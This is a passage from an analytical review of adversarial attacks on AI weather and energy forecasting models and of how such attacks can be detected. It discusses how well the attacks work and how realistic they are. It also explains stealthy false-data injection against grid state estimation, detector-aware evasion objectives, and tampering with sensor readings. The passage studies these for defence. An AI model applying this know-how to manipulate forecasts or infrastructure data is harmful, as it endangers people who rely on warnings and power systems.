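Small changes can have large effects in the real atmosphere too, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that the model is at fault. But ordinary error growth is too slow to explain the results. If errors double daily, a change of 0.07 °C grows to only 0.28 °C after two days. The attack moves the forecast further by making the effects of many small changes add up at one place. The open question is whether the real atmosphere would respond in the same way.

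Ueyama and colleagues provide some evidence that it would not. They studied whether small interventions in the atmosphere could reduce heavy rain, and used the attack as a comparison for their own method. They applied both to all 219 events in 2022 that exceeded a global threshold for extreme rain, changing only temperature and wind. The attack cut the forecast rain in the target areas by 95% on average. In the Indian and Mozambican examples, the rain almost disappeared without increasing nearby, although the moisture should have fallen somewhere. The largest changes were high in the atmosphere, where they should have little influence on local downpours.

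Their own method removed up to 85% of the forecast rain with smaller changes, concentrated lower in the atmosphere, and increased the rain forecast for neighbouring areas. They had an interest in making the older attack look crude, but the missing rain is hard to dismiss. The decisive test would be to run the altered analysis through a physical model, which they have not done. They expect that changes out of balance with the rest of the atmosphere could quickly die out in such a model.

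### FourCastNet and the comparison with noise

FourCastNet's developers tested the model by adding random noise to all its inputs, with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of each variable. The average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the undisturbed forecast, but this is a mild test because averaging removes much of the noise's effect.

Not all other models have this resistance. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) compared single forecasts from six models with and without strong random noise in the starting state. SFNO (the design behind FourCastNet's second version) and Microsoft's Aurora largely removed the noise, but GraphCast's and AIFS's forecasts were severely disturbed.

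Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, made calculated changes to ERA5 data for 2018 to try to make FourCastNet's 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours. When they could change all 20 input variables without limit, the forecast came closer to this false target than to the true temperatures. Changing only the two-metre temperature worked about as well. When they changed the temperature only over South America, the forecast there shifted but did not match the target. They suggest that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between regions.

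The attacks were smaller in total than the random noise they were compared with, but larger at the values they changed. The paper reports that the temperature-only change was 57% of the noise's total size, and the South American change 11%. But the noise covered 20 variables across the whole globe, while each attack changed one variable, and the South American attack changed it over only about 6% of the map. Spread over the values that changed, the totals come to about 0.76 and 0.59 standard deviations per value, compared with 0.3 for the noise.

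The changes were also large in degrees. Two-metre temperature has a global standard deviation of about 20 °C, because the globe includes both the tropics and the poles. If Arif and colleagues used FourCastNet's usual scaling, typical changes exceeded 10 °C. A station reading altered by that much would be 7 standard deviations from the background in our example. The experiment supports the claim that the direction of a change matters, but it is weak evidence that an attack on FourCastNet could go unnoticed.

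### Steering cyclones in GraphCast

An attacker may care more about where a hurricane is forecast to land than about the temperature at one place. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) gives the example of someone who moves a hurricane's forecast track towards oil refineries and profits from the reaction in energy markets.

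GraphCast does not predict cyclone tracks directly. A separate program, TempestExtremes, finds centres of low pressure with warm air above them and links these centres into tracks. It uses fixed rules that provide no useful gradient, so Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it and used that network's gradient instead. The lack of a gradient is therefore little obstacle to an attacker who can collect enough examples of the program's inputs and outputs.

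They tested two ways to change the tracks of ten major cyclones in forecasts of nine and a half days. A target track counted as reproduced if at least half of its points lay within 2 degrees, about 220 km, of the forecast track. Altering GraphCast's finished forecast reproduced 75% of the target tracks, but this attack would require an intruder at the forecasting centre or between the centre and its users. Altering only the input, which is closer to an attack through observations, reproduced 65%, compared with 4% for the best existing method.

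The attack on the input did worse as the target moved further from the original track. For Hurricane Zeta of 2020, Deng and colleagues tried four target tracks and also tried to remove the storm altogether:

| Target | Average distance from the original track | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No storm | – | Storm removed |
| Farthest track | 755 km | Original track removed, but no storm on the target track |
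| Second-farthest track | 480 km | Only the early part matched |
| Second-nearest track | 240 km | Counted as reproduced |
| Nearest track | 180 km | Counted as reproduced |

The two successes are less impressive than they look because, with a tolerance of 220 km, the original track might itself have counted as a match for a target only 180 km away. This objection applies less to the result for all ten storms, since the targets in the published examples were on average at least 440 km from the original tracks.

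Deng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. A distant target may need larger changes than the budget allows, and an attacker who can alter only two starting states has limited control over the 38 forecast steps that follow. If so, hiding a storm from the forecast may be easier than moving it to a chosen location, which is worrying for a warning service.

The limit on changes was also generous, at three standard deviations for any value, although the largest changes were concentrated in a few areas. The altered inputs included heights of about 6,460 m for the 500 hPa pressure level, while the highest value in the data for 285 unaltered cyclones was about 6,030 m. Deng and colleagues describe this as slightly outside the normal range and suggest a tighter limit, but an excess of 430 m would be obvious to a meteorologist. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) steered forecasts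 at chosen places while controlling how much the data changed at different scales in space and time.

### Electricity demand and other time series

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) says research on attacks against time-series forecasts is recent and still limited compared with work on images. But attacks on electricity forecasts face fewer obstacles than attacks on weather forecasts, because many electricity models use meter readings without data assimilation.

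Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a small neural network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead from minute-by-minute data. Their attacker has white-box access to the network but sees only recent readings. It alters the input at fewer than 10% of time steps, choosing them by how uncertain the model is. The attack raised prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 for a group of 25 homes in Texas and up to 2.17 for another household.

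These factors cover only the steps under attack. If the attacker alters one step in ten, and the error at the other nine stays at its usual level, the overall error rises by a factor of

√(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 2.42²) ≈ 1.2

or about 20%. That may still be costly if the attacked steps fall at peak demand. The choice of steps is also confusing. Tokgoz and colleagues say that they attack when the model is most confident, but their rule selects the widest prediction intervals, which normally indicate the least confidence. If the rule picks out periods of erratic demand, errors there would be high even without an attack, and part of the increase could come from the selection.

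A single household is also an unlikely target. A utility adds up readings from thousands of homes, so to move its forecast an attacker would need to alter many meters or the system that collects their readings. The experiment is more relevant to a building or a small local grid that plans using readings from a few meters.

### How realistic are these attacks?

All the weather attacks used the model's parameters, which a forecasting centre could keep secret. Imgrund and colleagues say that most leading models are public, but concede that secrecy would make an attack much harder. Without the parameters, an attacker can't compute gradients and has to submit many trial inputs and watch how the forecast responds. They estimate that even 1,000 trials on an operational model that runs every 12 hours would take 500 days. An attacker could instead train a copy of the model on its published forecasts,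 but that would also be slow.

Keeping a model secret is less useful if a close relative is public, as with NOAA's AIGFS, a fine-tuned version of GraphCast. An attacker could calculate changes on the public model and hope that they also work on the operational one. When Ueyama and colleagues gave GraphCast the changes they had calculated for GenCast, the amount of rain forecast decreased in the Indian and Brazilian cases but did not decrease enough in the Japanese one. GenCast and GraphCast differ considerably in design, so a fine-tuned copy would probably be easier to attack than this test suggests. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* summarises an earlier study by Mode and Hoque, which found that attacks on time-series forecasts also carry over between three types of neural network.

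Outside weather forecasting, the 500-day estimate does not apply to a model that answers requests at any time. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), which proposes a defence for energy forecasts, cites an attack on language-model forecasters that needs only repeated queries, not gradients.

A more serious objection is that the three weather attacks changed the analysis directly, whereas a real attacker would have to change observations. In the notation of the one-variable example, changing the observations by δy changes the analysis by roughly Kδy. The attacker can therefore produce only the patterns that the gain K makes from the instruments they control, and only if the altered values pass quality control. Because K spreads each change over nearby places and related variables, the attacker could not produce many of the patterns that are possible when editing the grid directly.

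Control over only some of the inputs also greatly weakens the attack. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an attacker who controls 100 of them can move the forecast by only

0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1 °C

which is no more than the effect of random noise in all the inputs. A real forecast depends much more on some places than on others, so an attacker with the right 100 instruments could do better. None of the three studies measured how much of the effect would survive this restriction.

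Imgrund and colleagues reply that they allowed only a realistic amount of noise. This is a fair answer about the size of the changes but doesn't address their pattern. They also expected learned models to take over assimilation, which would let an attacker compute gradients for individual observations. Models such as AI-DOP and the high-resolution OMG-HD, which Seo and colleagues cite, have started to take over this step. An attacker who had such a model's parameters could calculate how the forecast responds to a particular thermometer or satellite channel, but would still need to control enough instruments.

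An attacker also has to deal with a new forecast every few hours, whereas the experiments altered the starting point of only one. If an attacker invents a storm two days ahead and the next analysis is clean, the storm disappears from the forecast 12 hours later. That could still cause losses where software trades energy on each new forecast, but a city would probably not evacuate because of a single forecast. Hiding a real storm is harder, because the attacker has to keep altering observations until it arrives. The changes have less time to grow in each new forecast, while more and more instruments measure the storm itself.

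Imgrund and colleagues accept that the attacker would have to persist, but argue that persistence could help, because errors carry over from one analysis to the next and the attacker could spread smaller changes over a longer period. They did not test this, but it is plausible where few other instruments correct the background, as with the slowly drifting sensor.

The attacker must also calculate the changes before the analysis exists. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using an earlier forecast of it. By definition, that forecast differs from the truth by about one background error. If the 7% reading is right, this is about 14 times the largest change they allowed. The changes might work despite this mismatch, since the attack already tolerates GenCast's randomness, but a convincing test would calculate them from the forecast and apply them to the analysis that followed.

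## Can a manipulated input be told from a clean one?

Imgrund and colleagues changed GenCast's input by far too little for a limit on single values to catch. In the same paper, Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection in general is not a viable defence. Their argument has three steps:

- The attacker changes each value by much less than its normal error.
- The defender does not know the true state of the atmosphere, only how large errors normally are.
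- A manipulated analysis therefore looks like a clean one with slightly more noise, and the difference is too small to detect.

The argument is convincing if a defender can check only the size of the errors. But errors also form patterns in space and between variables, and knowing these patterns can help a defender detect manipulation as well as help an attacker hide it.

### A test of the total noise

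Imgrund and colleagues treat the analysis as the truth plus random error with variance σ_b². If the attacker's change behaves like independent noise with standard deviation ε, the total variance rises to

σ_b² + ε²

A chi-square test for variance checks whether the variance is higher than normal. The researchers assumed that the defender knows the normal variance exactly and that it never changes, although no real forecasting centre knows this much. They estimated the smallest change that would produce an extreme forecast for each place and time they attacked, and calculated the chance that the test would detect it. They did the same for AdvDM and DP-Attacker, the two older attacks they had tried on GenCast.

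| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |

The older attacks are easy to detect because they need much more noise to produce an extreme. The exception is DP-Attacker on temperature, the only case where an older attack reached the extreme within the budget.

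A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which Imgrund and colleagues do not give. A test for extra variance flags noisier inputs at least as often as clean ones, so if they used the same limit throughout, it flagged at most 0.2% of clean inputs. That limit is strict, and a looser one would detect more attacks. The size of the gain depends on the number of values in the test.

A variance estimated from n independent values has a relative standard error of √(2/n). That is about 0.55% for one variable at all 65,160 grid points, and about 0.045% for GenCast's ten million input values. The attack on wind or temperature requires raising the noise by about 0.08%, which raises the variance by about 0.16%.

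| Rise in noise | Rise in variance | In standard errors, 65,160 values | In standard errors, 10 million values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.9 | 11.2 |

If a centre accepted false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, the test would detect a 0.08% rise about 9% of the time with 65,160 values and about 97% of the time with ten million. So the attack is detectable in principle, given enough independent values.

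In practice the values are not independent, because errors at neighbouring points and in related variables tend to occur together. If every 100 values are worth only one independent value, the ten million are equivalent to 100,000 independent values, and the standard error rises to 0.45%. The defender would also need to know the normal variance very precisely. An estimate of σ_b that is off by 1% makes the variance wrong by 2%, more than twelve times the effect of the attack. Background errors change with the weather and the season, so an estimate within 1% would be very good. The conclusion that this particular test would fail therefore seems right.

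The results also help to settle what the paper's percentages mean. If the largest allowed change were only 0.25% of σ_b, it would raise the variance by about 0.0006%, and the test would flag manipulated inputs hardly more often than clean ones. But the test detected 46% of DP-Attacker's temperature changes, which on average stay within the limit. This supports the other reading, in which the total noise rises by 0.25% and the change itself is about 7% of σ_b.

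### What the variance test leaves out

Natural errors at neighbouring places are usually similar. Suppose the background errors at two neighbouring points each have a standard deviation of 1 °C and a correlation of 0.9. One attacker warms both points by 0.3 °C, while another warms one and cools the other by 0.3 °C. Both attacks add the same amount to the sum of squares, so a variance test can't distinguish them. But the second changes the temperature difference between the points by 0.6 °C, which is more than the standard deviation of the background error in that difference, √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 0.45 °C.

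*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes a standard detector that takes such relationships into account. It comes from control engineering, which deals with the automatic operation of machines and industrial processes. The detector combines the departures r and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds their variances and correlations, into one score:

z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r

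For two points with standard deviations of 1 and correlation ρ, this becomes

z = (r₁ + r₂)²/(2(1 + ρ)) + (r₁ − r₂)²/(2(1 − ρ))

Warming both points adds about 0.09 to an otherwise perfect score of zero, while warming one and cooling the other adds 1.8, about 19 times as much. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the defender can calculate the exact limit on z for a chosen false-alarm rate.

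An attacker can respond by choosing changes that look natural. Arif and colleagues made their attack on FourCastNet smooth for this reason, and in the two-point example a smooth change is harder to detect. They also limited the number of variables that change, which may make the attack easier to detect. Errors in temperature, pressure and wind are related, so a change in temperature alone can stand out.

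If an attacker alters observations, data assimilation would produce much of this smoothness automatically, because it spreads each altered reading over the grid in the patterns that background errors normally follow. The resulting analysis would probably be harder to tell from a clean one than the analyses that Imgrund and colleagues edited directly, but the attack would also be weaker.

The variance test makes no use of the feature that makes the attack effective, which is that many tiny changes all push the forecast the same way. A 0.08% rise in noise corresponds to a change of about 4% of σ_b at each point. Suppose that the defender knew the pattern of these changes and could add up the errors with matching signs and weights. With independent errors at 65,160 points, the attack would shift this sum by

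0.04 × √65,160 ≈ 10 standard deviations

compared with 0.3 standard errors in the variance test.

The defender does not know the pattern, because it depends on the place, time and outcome the attacker chose. But the defender could use the forecast model to calculate the pattern that would most increase the wind over London, for example, and look for it in the difference between the analysis and the background. The main difficulty is that natural background errors also tend to build up in fast-growing patterns. When observations reveal a real storm that the background missed, the correction may match the pattern an attacker would use to add a false one to the forecast.

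*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical example of an attack that one detector can miss and another can catch. It compares a detector that adds up squared deviations with one that calculates the probability of the whole sequence of measurements. When measurements are very frequent, a drift added by an attacker changes that probability but leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

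### A detector that learns weather patterns

Deng and colleagues tested a detector that uses spatial patterns on the altered inputs they had used to steer cyclones in GraphCast. They applied principal component analysis to clean inputs from a set of 285 cyclones, excluding any within seven days of the ten test storms. For each variable, they kept the patterns that together explained 95% of the variance and measured the error in reconstructing each input from them. They divided this error by the average error on clean inputs, then averaged over 11 groups of variables to get one score per input.

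The detector had three alarm limits, set at the 95th, 98th and 99th percentiles of the clean scores. A second version gave more weight to the variables that the attack disturbed most. Its weights were chosen from examples of the attack on nine storms, and it was then tested on the tenth, with each storm held out in turn.

| Share of clean inputs below the limit | Attacks detected, equal weights | Attacks detected, tuned weights |
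|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 80% |
| 98% | 10% | 70% |
| 99% | 0% | 0% |

The equal-weights detector also caught every input altered by a rival attack, at all three limits. Inputs altered by that attack scored 165 on average, compared with 0.8 for clean inputs and 1.1 for those altered by Deng and colleagues' attack. As in the variance test, crude attacks are easy to detect, so detecting them reliably is only weak evidence that a detector works.

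The tuned results are encouraging, but they come from only ten storms. A 95% confidence interval for the 30% figure runs from about 7% to 65%, and for the 80% figure from about 44% to 97%. The tuned detector raised no false alarms on the ten clean inputs, but the true rate could still be as high as 30%. The drop from 70% to 0% between the last two limits may also be due more to the limit than to the attack. With at most 285 clean inputs, the 99th percentile depends on about three of them, so a few unusual cyclones can raise it.

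At the 95% limit, a centre that produces four analyses a day would get a false alarm about every five days, which is too often if each alarm stops the forecast.

Averaging over the whole globe is probably a weakness of the score. If an attacker changes 1% of the map and raises the squared error there tenfold, the average rises by only 9%. A limit on the largest local error might have caught attacks that the average missed, such as those with the implausible 500 hPa heights mentioned earlier.

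The tuned detector also had an advantage that a real defender might lack, because the examples used to tune it came from the same attack program as the test cases. A different program could disturb other variables, which the detector would give less weight after tuning.

### Changes that leave every residual the same

Some manipulations escape a standard check completely, however large they are. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for the method that grid operators use to estimate the condition of a network from its meters. In its simplified linear form, m meter readings z depend on n unknown quantities x:

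z = Hx + e

The matrix H describes how each meter responds to each unknown quantity, and e holds the meter errors. Software finds the best estimate x̂ and calculates the residuals z − Hx̂, the differences between the readings and the values the estimate implies. It raises an alarm if the residuals are too large overall.

An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by c adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

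(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

These are exactly the old residuals. If the clean readings pass the check, the false ones pass too, whatever the size of c.

For example, suppose three thermometers measure the same air. There is one unknown temperature, so H is a column of three ones. If the thermometers are equally accurate, the best estimate is the mean of their readings.

| Change | Readings (°C) | Estimate (°C) | Residuals (°C) |
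|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2, 17.9, 17.9 | 18.0 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 |
| First thermometer +4 °C | 22.2, 17.9, 17.9 | 19.3 | 2.9, −1.4, −1.4 |
| All three +4 °C | 22.2, 21.9, 21.9 | 22.0 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 |

If each thermometer has an error of 1 °C, a check with a 1% false alarm rate triggers an alarm when the sum of squared residuals exceeds 9.2. Shifting one thermometer raises the sum to 12.3, which triggers the alarm. Shifting all three leaves the sum at 0.06, the same as for the clean readings, even though the estimate is now 4 °C too warm.

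Liu and colleagues proved that control of any m − n + 1 meters is enough for such an attack, which for the thermometers means all three. In a large grid each meter responds to only a few nearby quantities, so an attacker who controls the right meters can need far fewer. In a standard test network with 1,122 meters, ten were usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one chosen quantity, and the most vulnerable quantity needed only four. An attacker who could not choose the meters needed many more. Controlling 30% of them gave about a 60% chance of finding at least one undetectable change. The attacker must also know H, which power companies usually keep secret.

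Weather centres have some protection because the background acts as an extra reading that the attacker has not altered. With a background of 18 °C and the usual error sizes, a mean reading of 22 °C is 4/√(1 + 1/3) ≈ 3.5 standard deviations from the background. The protection disappears if the attacker also moves the background, for example with the slow drift described earlier. Many electricity and river forecasts have no background.

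The three shifted thermometers escape the residual check, but another kind of check might catch them. Control engineers use a stricter definition that covers every possible detector. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) defines an attack as strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess, which requires the attacked data to have exactly the same probability distribution as clean data. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) also defines a weaker form, which limits how quickly a detector's false-alarm rate can fall as more data arrive. Imgrund and colleagues' attack does not meet the strict definition because it adds some variance. Their argument depends on the difference being too small to detect in the available data.

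### One hundred small nudges

A defender can detect a small coordinated change across many stations if the stations' errors are independent, which was the assumption in the earlier example of 100 slightly warmed stations. Under that assumption, shifting each station by only 0.3 standard deviations of the normal departure from the background moves the mean of the 100 departures by 3 standard errors.

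But departures in one region share part of their error, because they all use the same background. If every pair of stations has a correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of N stations is

[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N

With N = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.307 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the same nudge is about 0.5 standard errors. Adding stations hardly helps, since even 10,000 would leave the standard deviation at 0.55. A correlation of 0.3 is not an extreme assumption. It would be 0.5 if the stations and the background had equal error sizes and the background were wrong by the same amount everywhere in the region.

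The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best test between two fully specified hypotheses. For normally distributed errors and a nudge of known size, it gives the highest detection rate any test of the same data could achieve. In the table, the test may raise false alarms on 5% of clean inputs.

| What the defender tests | Shift in standard errors | Highest possible detection rate |
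|---|---|---|
| One station | 0.3 | 9% |
| Mean of 100 stations, independent errors | 3.0 | 91% |
| Mean of 100 stations, correlation 0.3 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Mean of 100 altered stations minus mean of 100 unaltered ones, correlation 0.3 | 2.5 | 81% |

The last row shows that correlation can also help the defender. If another 100 stations share the same background error but the attacker has not altered them, subtracting their mean from the mean of the altered stations removes the shared error. The difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.12, which is small enough for the nudge to be visible again.

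The defender could make this comparison between stations on one relay computer and stations on another in the same region. The comparison fails if the two groups differ for a natural reason, such as a front lying between them, or if the attacker controls both.

Waiting for more data is of limited help, because the background meanwhile moves towards the false readings and the departures shrink. If they did not shrink, 30 analyses would bring the shift in the simple mean back to about 3 standard errors, assuming that the nudge continued and the errors were independent from one analysis to the next.

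### Attackers who know the detector

Deng and colleagues' attacker did not take the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed why this matters by defeating all ten detectors of altered images that they studied, including three that used principal components. They distinguished attackers who do not know that a detector exists, those who know its type, and those who know all its parameters. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker accounted for it, every attack succeeded, with changes only about 10% larger on average.

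A weather attacker could adapt in the same way. To evade a detector with score S, the attacker adds this score to the original objective A and minimises

A(f(x_a + δ)) + λS(x_a + δ)

where λ sets how much importance the attacker gives to staying hidden.

A principal-component detector can also miss the kind of attack that Liu and colleagues found, as the earlier example of two thermometers warmed together showed. If V is the matrix of retained patterns, adding Vc to the input leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, just as adding Hc does in a power grid. Deng and colleagues' detector keeps fewer than 285 patterns for each variable's map because it learned them from at most 285 inputs. An attacker restricted to these patterns would have much less freedom than one who can edit 65,160 grid points separately. The restriction might greatly weaken the attack, but only a test with an attacker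 who adapts to the detector would show by how much.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on water-distribution systems in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. Their attackers altered sensor readings to hide a physical disturbance from detectors that use reconstruction error. Replaying old, normal readings increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the data channels, because the replayed values did not fit the remaining ones. This is good evidence that relationships between sensors help expose crude tampering.

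An attacker who took those relationships into account did much better. In data from a system with 82 sensors, the detector caught 68% of disturbances, but only 12% after the attacker altered the readings from four sensors. Erba and colleagues also trained an autoencoder to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones, without access to the detector's parameters. The altered readings evaded three types of neural-network detector, and the method took only milliseconds, fast enough to use on a running system.

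Having to stay hidden limits the damage an attacker can do to a forecast but does not prevent it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) measured the damage possible when an attacker's only constraint is to stay below the alarm limit. For one electricity customer, they chose a limit that gave four or five false alarms a month. Attacks that stayed below it raised the average forecast error from 46 to 225 kW, even though the model had already been trained to resist attacks.

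The damage varied greatly between datasets. Before any such training, undetected attacks multiplied the error of a San Francisco traffic model by almost six, but raised the error of a river-flow model by only 14%. A detector that misses most attacks may therefore be adequate for the river-flow model, if the attacks it misses do little harm.

Anand and Pappas also designed an attack that does not require access to the forecasting model. It rescales the input so that the forecast error stays just below the alarm limit. On the traffic data, it caused almost four times as much error as their gradient-based attack. However, the calculation uses the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

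There is also a theoretical reason to doubt very high detection rates. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that reliably handles changes up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2 without rejecting anything. Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered input, the classifier uses the detector's answer. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original input is in that range. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector's guarantee covers it and the answer is correct.

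The search can take too much computing to be a practical way of building robust classifiers, so Tramèr uses it to check whether published results are plausible. Of 14 detectors for altered images, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One reported 75% accuracy, which implied a classifier that would beat the existing record of 30%. The main reason for these implausible results was that most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

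Tramèr's proof is about classifiers, which choose between labels, but the same reasoning works for forecasts if we replace "the correct label" with, for example, "a forecast within 2 °C of the one from clean data". A detector that caught every harmful change up to a given size would then provide a way, though possibly a slow one, to make forecasts that withstand changes half as large.

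## Robust models, and the sensitivity that a forecast needs

A forecasting centre that cannot detect every altered input can still try to make its model less sensitive to altered inputs. A small change to a picture should not change the label an image classifier gives it. A forecast, however, is a number or a map of numbers, and almost any change to the input changes it slightly, so someone has to decide how much change is acceptable.

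### Robustness for a number

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, use a definition with two limits. A model f is robust at the input x if

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ τ whenever size(δ) ≤ R

The tolerance τ is the largest acceptable shift in the forecast, and the radius R is the largest change to the input that the guarantee covers. For a map, the tolerance should apply to each location separately, because a false storm that adds 20 m/s of wind over a thousandth of the globe changes the global average by only 0.02 m/s.

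This definition compares a forecast with the model's own forecast from clean data, not with the actual weather. A model that predicts 12 °C every day satisfies it for any radius. *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting* (Schmidt, Akila and colleagues, 2026), a white paper written for ECMWF, instead defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance under altered conditions. A useful model has to satisfy both definitions, and testing the second requires comparing forecasts from clean and corrupted inputs with the weather that followed.

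### Why a weather model must be sensitive

Suppose that two real weather situations differ by 0.5 °C over some region, and that the difference doubles every day. After three days they differ by 4 °C. If a very stable model gives forecasts for the two that differ by at most 1 °C, at least one forecast must be wrong by

(4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 °C

however well its developers trained it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore advise against tuning a weather model until it reaches some fixed radius. They want robustness only as far as it leaves the model able to follow unstable weather.

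Tampering complicates this, because someone who heats a thermometer changes the input but not the weather, so the forecast should stay the same. The model receives only the altered input, so it has to respond in the way that works best on average. It can safely ignore patterns that neither real weather nor ordinary errors produce, but its forecasts get worse if it ignores patterns that occur in real weather.

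A model's sensitivity to a change in the atmosphere's state is physical if the real atmosphere would respond to that change in much the same way, and artificial otherwise. A good defence would remove only the artificial sensitivity.

### Learned models and the butterfly effect

Atmospheric differences as large as today's analysis errors double daily, but much smaller ones grow far faster at first because thunderstorms amplify them. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe the sequence: cloud patterns become completely different within 6 to 12 hours, waves and outflow from the storms spread the differences, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns are unpredictable. They use "butterfly effect" only for this fast growth, which would limit forecasts even with nearly perfect observations. It takes over once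 the initial errors shrink to about 10% of their present size. The attack on GenCast probably used changes of up to 7% of the background error, which is roughly in that range.

Selz and Craig first tested a learned model in 2023. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, they compared Huawei's Pangu-Weather with ICON, the German weather service's physical model. They ran five forecasts with each model from slightly different starting conditions and measured how far the winds diverged. With initial differences as large as real analysis errors, the two models roughly agreed, though Pangu-Weather's spread energy (the variance of the winds) was too low by a factor of 1.9 after three days. With differences a thousand times smaller, ICON's spread grew very rapidly, while Pangu-Weather's energy only tripled in three days and ended five orders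 of magnitude below ICON's.

The 2026 study added Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, the second version of FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with learned parts. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast error growth. GraphCast's error growth came closest to ICON's, but it was spread evenly over the map, while ICON's was concentrated where it rained. Selz and Craig concluded that the fast growth in the learned models came from numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when they ran the same model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, which a meteorological cause would not easily explain.

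All these runs started on one date, 26 June 2021, as did those in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), which tested four learned ensembles: GenCast, the ensemble version of AIFS, FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread grew realistically in all four. The paper also reports that learned models do not reproduce the fast growth at small scales well. At 400 km, however, only NeuralGCM could be tested clearly, and it did not reproduce that growth. The other three already had as much spread there as ECMWF's physical ensemble at the first forecast step, which left little room for growth.

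The absence of this growth may even help ordinary forecasts. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the absence to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained networks of identical design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the explosive growth. Those trained on only the slow variables, at longer intervals, did not reproduce it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate.

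They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days but shows no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version shows something like the effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may arise because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps and adds a small error at each. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the growth of small differences in the 1-hour version is not clearly physical, because it is not always strongest where it rains.

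### Too little sensitivity and too much

As the earlier example with 10,000 inputs showed, a model that withstands random noise may still be easy to attack, because it can respond weakly to almost every pattern of change and very strongly to a few. Anand and Pappas give the mathematics for a simplified version of their time-series forecaster, in which a matrix H turns past readings into forecasts. H's largest singular value is the most that an input change of size 1 can change the forecast.

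Suppose that a model has 10,000 independent patterns of input, stretches one of them by a factor of 100 and shrinks all the others by half. A random change contains a little of every pattern, so its typical growth is the root mean square of the factors:

√((100² + 9,999 × 0.5²)/10,000) ≈ 1.1

A model that strongly amplifies only one pattern of input change would hardly amplify random noise in a test, but an attacker who found that pattern could make a change grow a hundredfold.

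The real atmosphere also has fast-growing patterns, so a large factor does not prove that a model is flawed. ECMWF calculates some of these patterns and adds them to the starting states of its physical ensemble. A model is flawed if it responds strongly to patterns that the atmosphere would damp.

The most direct way to find artificial sensitivities is to make the same change in a learned model and a physical one. If the learned model warms London by 5 °C and the physical model by 0.5 °C, about nine tenths of the learned model's response is probably artificial. But the physical model is an imperfect reference. In the 2023 study, ICON with a 20 km grid produced only a quarter as much spread energy after three days as ICON with a 2.5 km grid. The finer version is impractical for routine attack checks because it took 1.3 million processor-core hours, compared with 2,900 for the coarser version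 and 16 for Pangu-Weather.

Ueyama and colleagues used three checks on GenCast that need less computation. They looked at which heights and variables a change affects, whether it pushes the model's refinement steps off their usual path, and whether it also alters another model's forecast. The first check showed that the attack produced implausible changes, and the second showed that it pushed the refinement steps well off their usual path. The third check provides weaker evidence, because most learned models train on ERA5 and may share the same artificial responses.

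### Starting from noise, or from a cat

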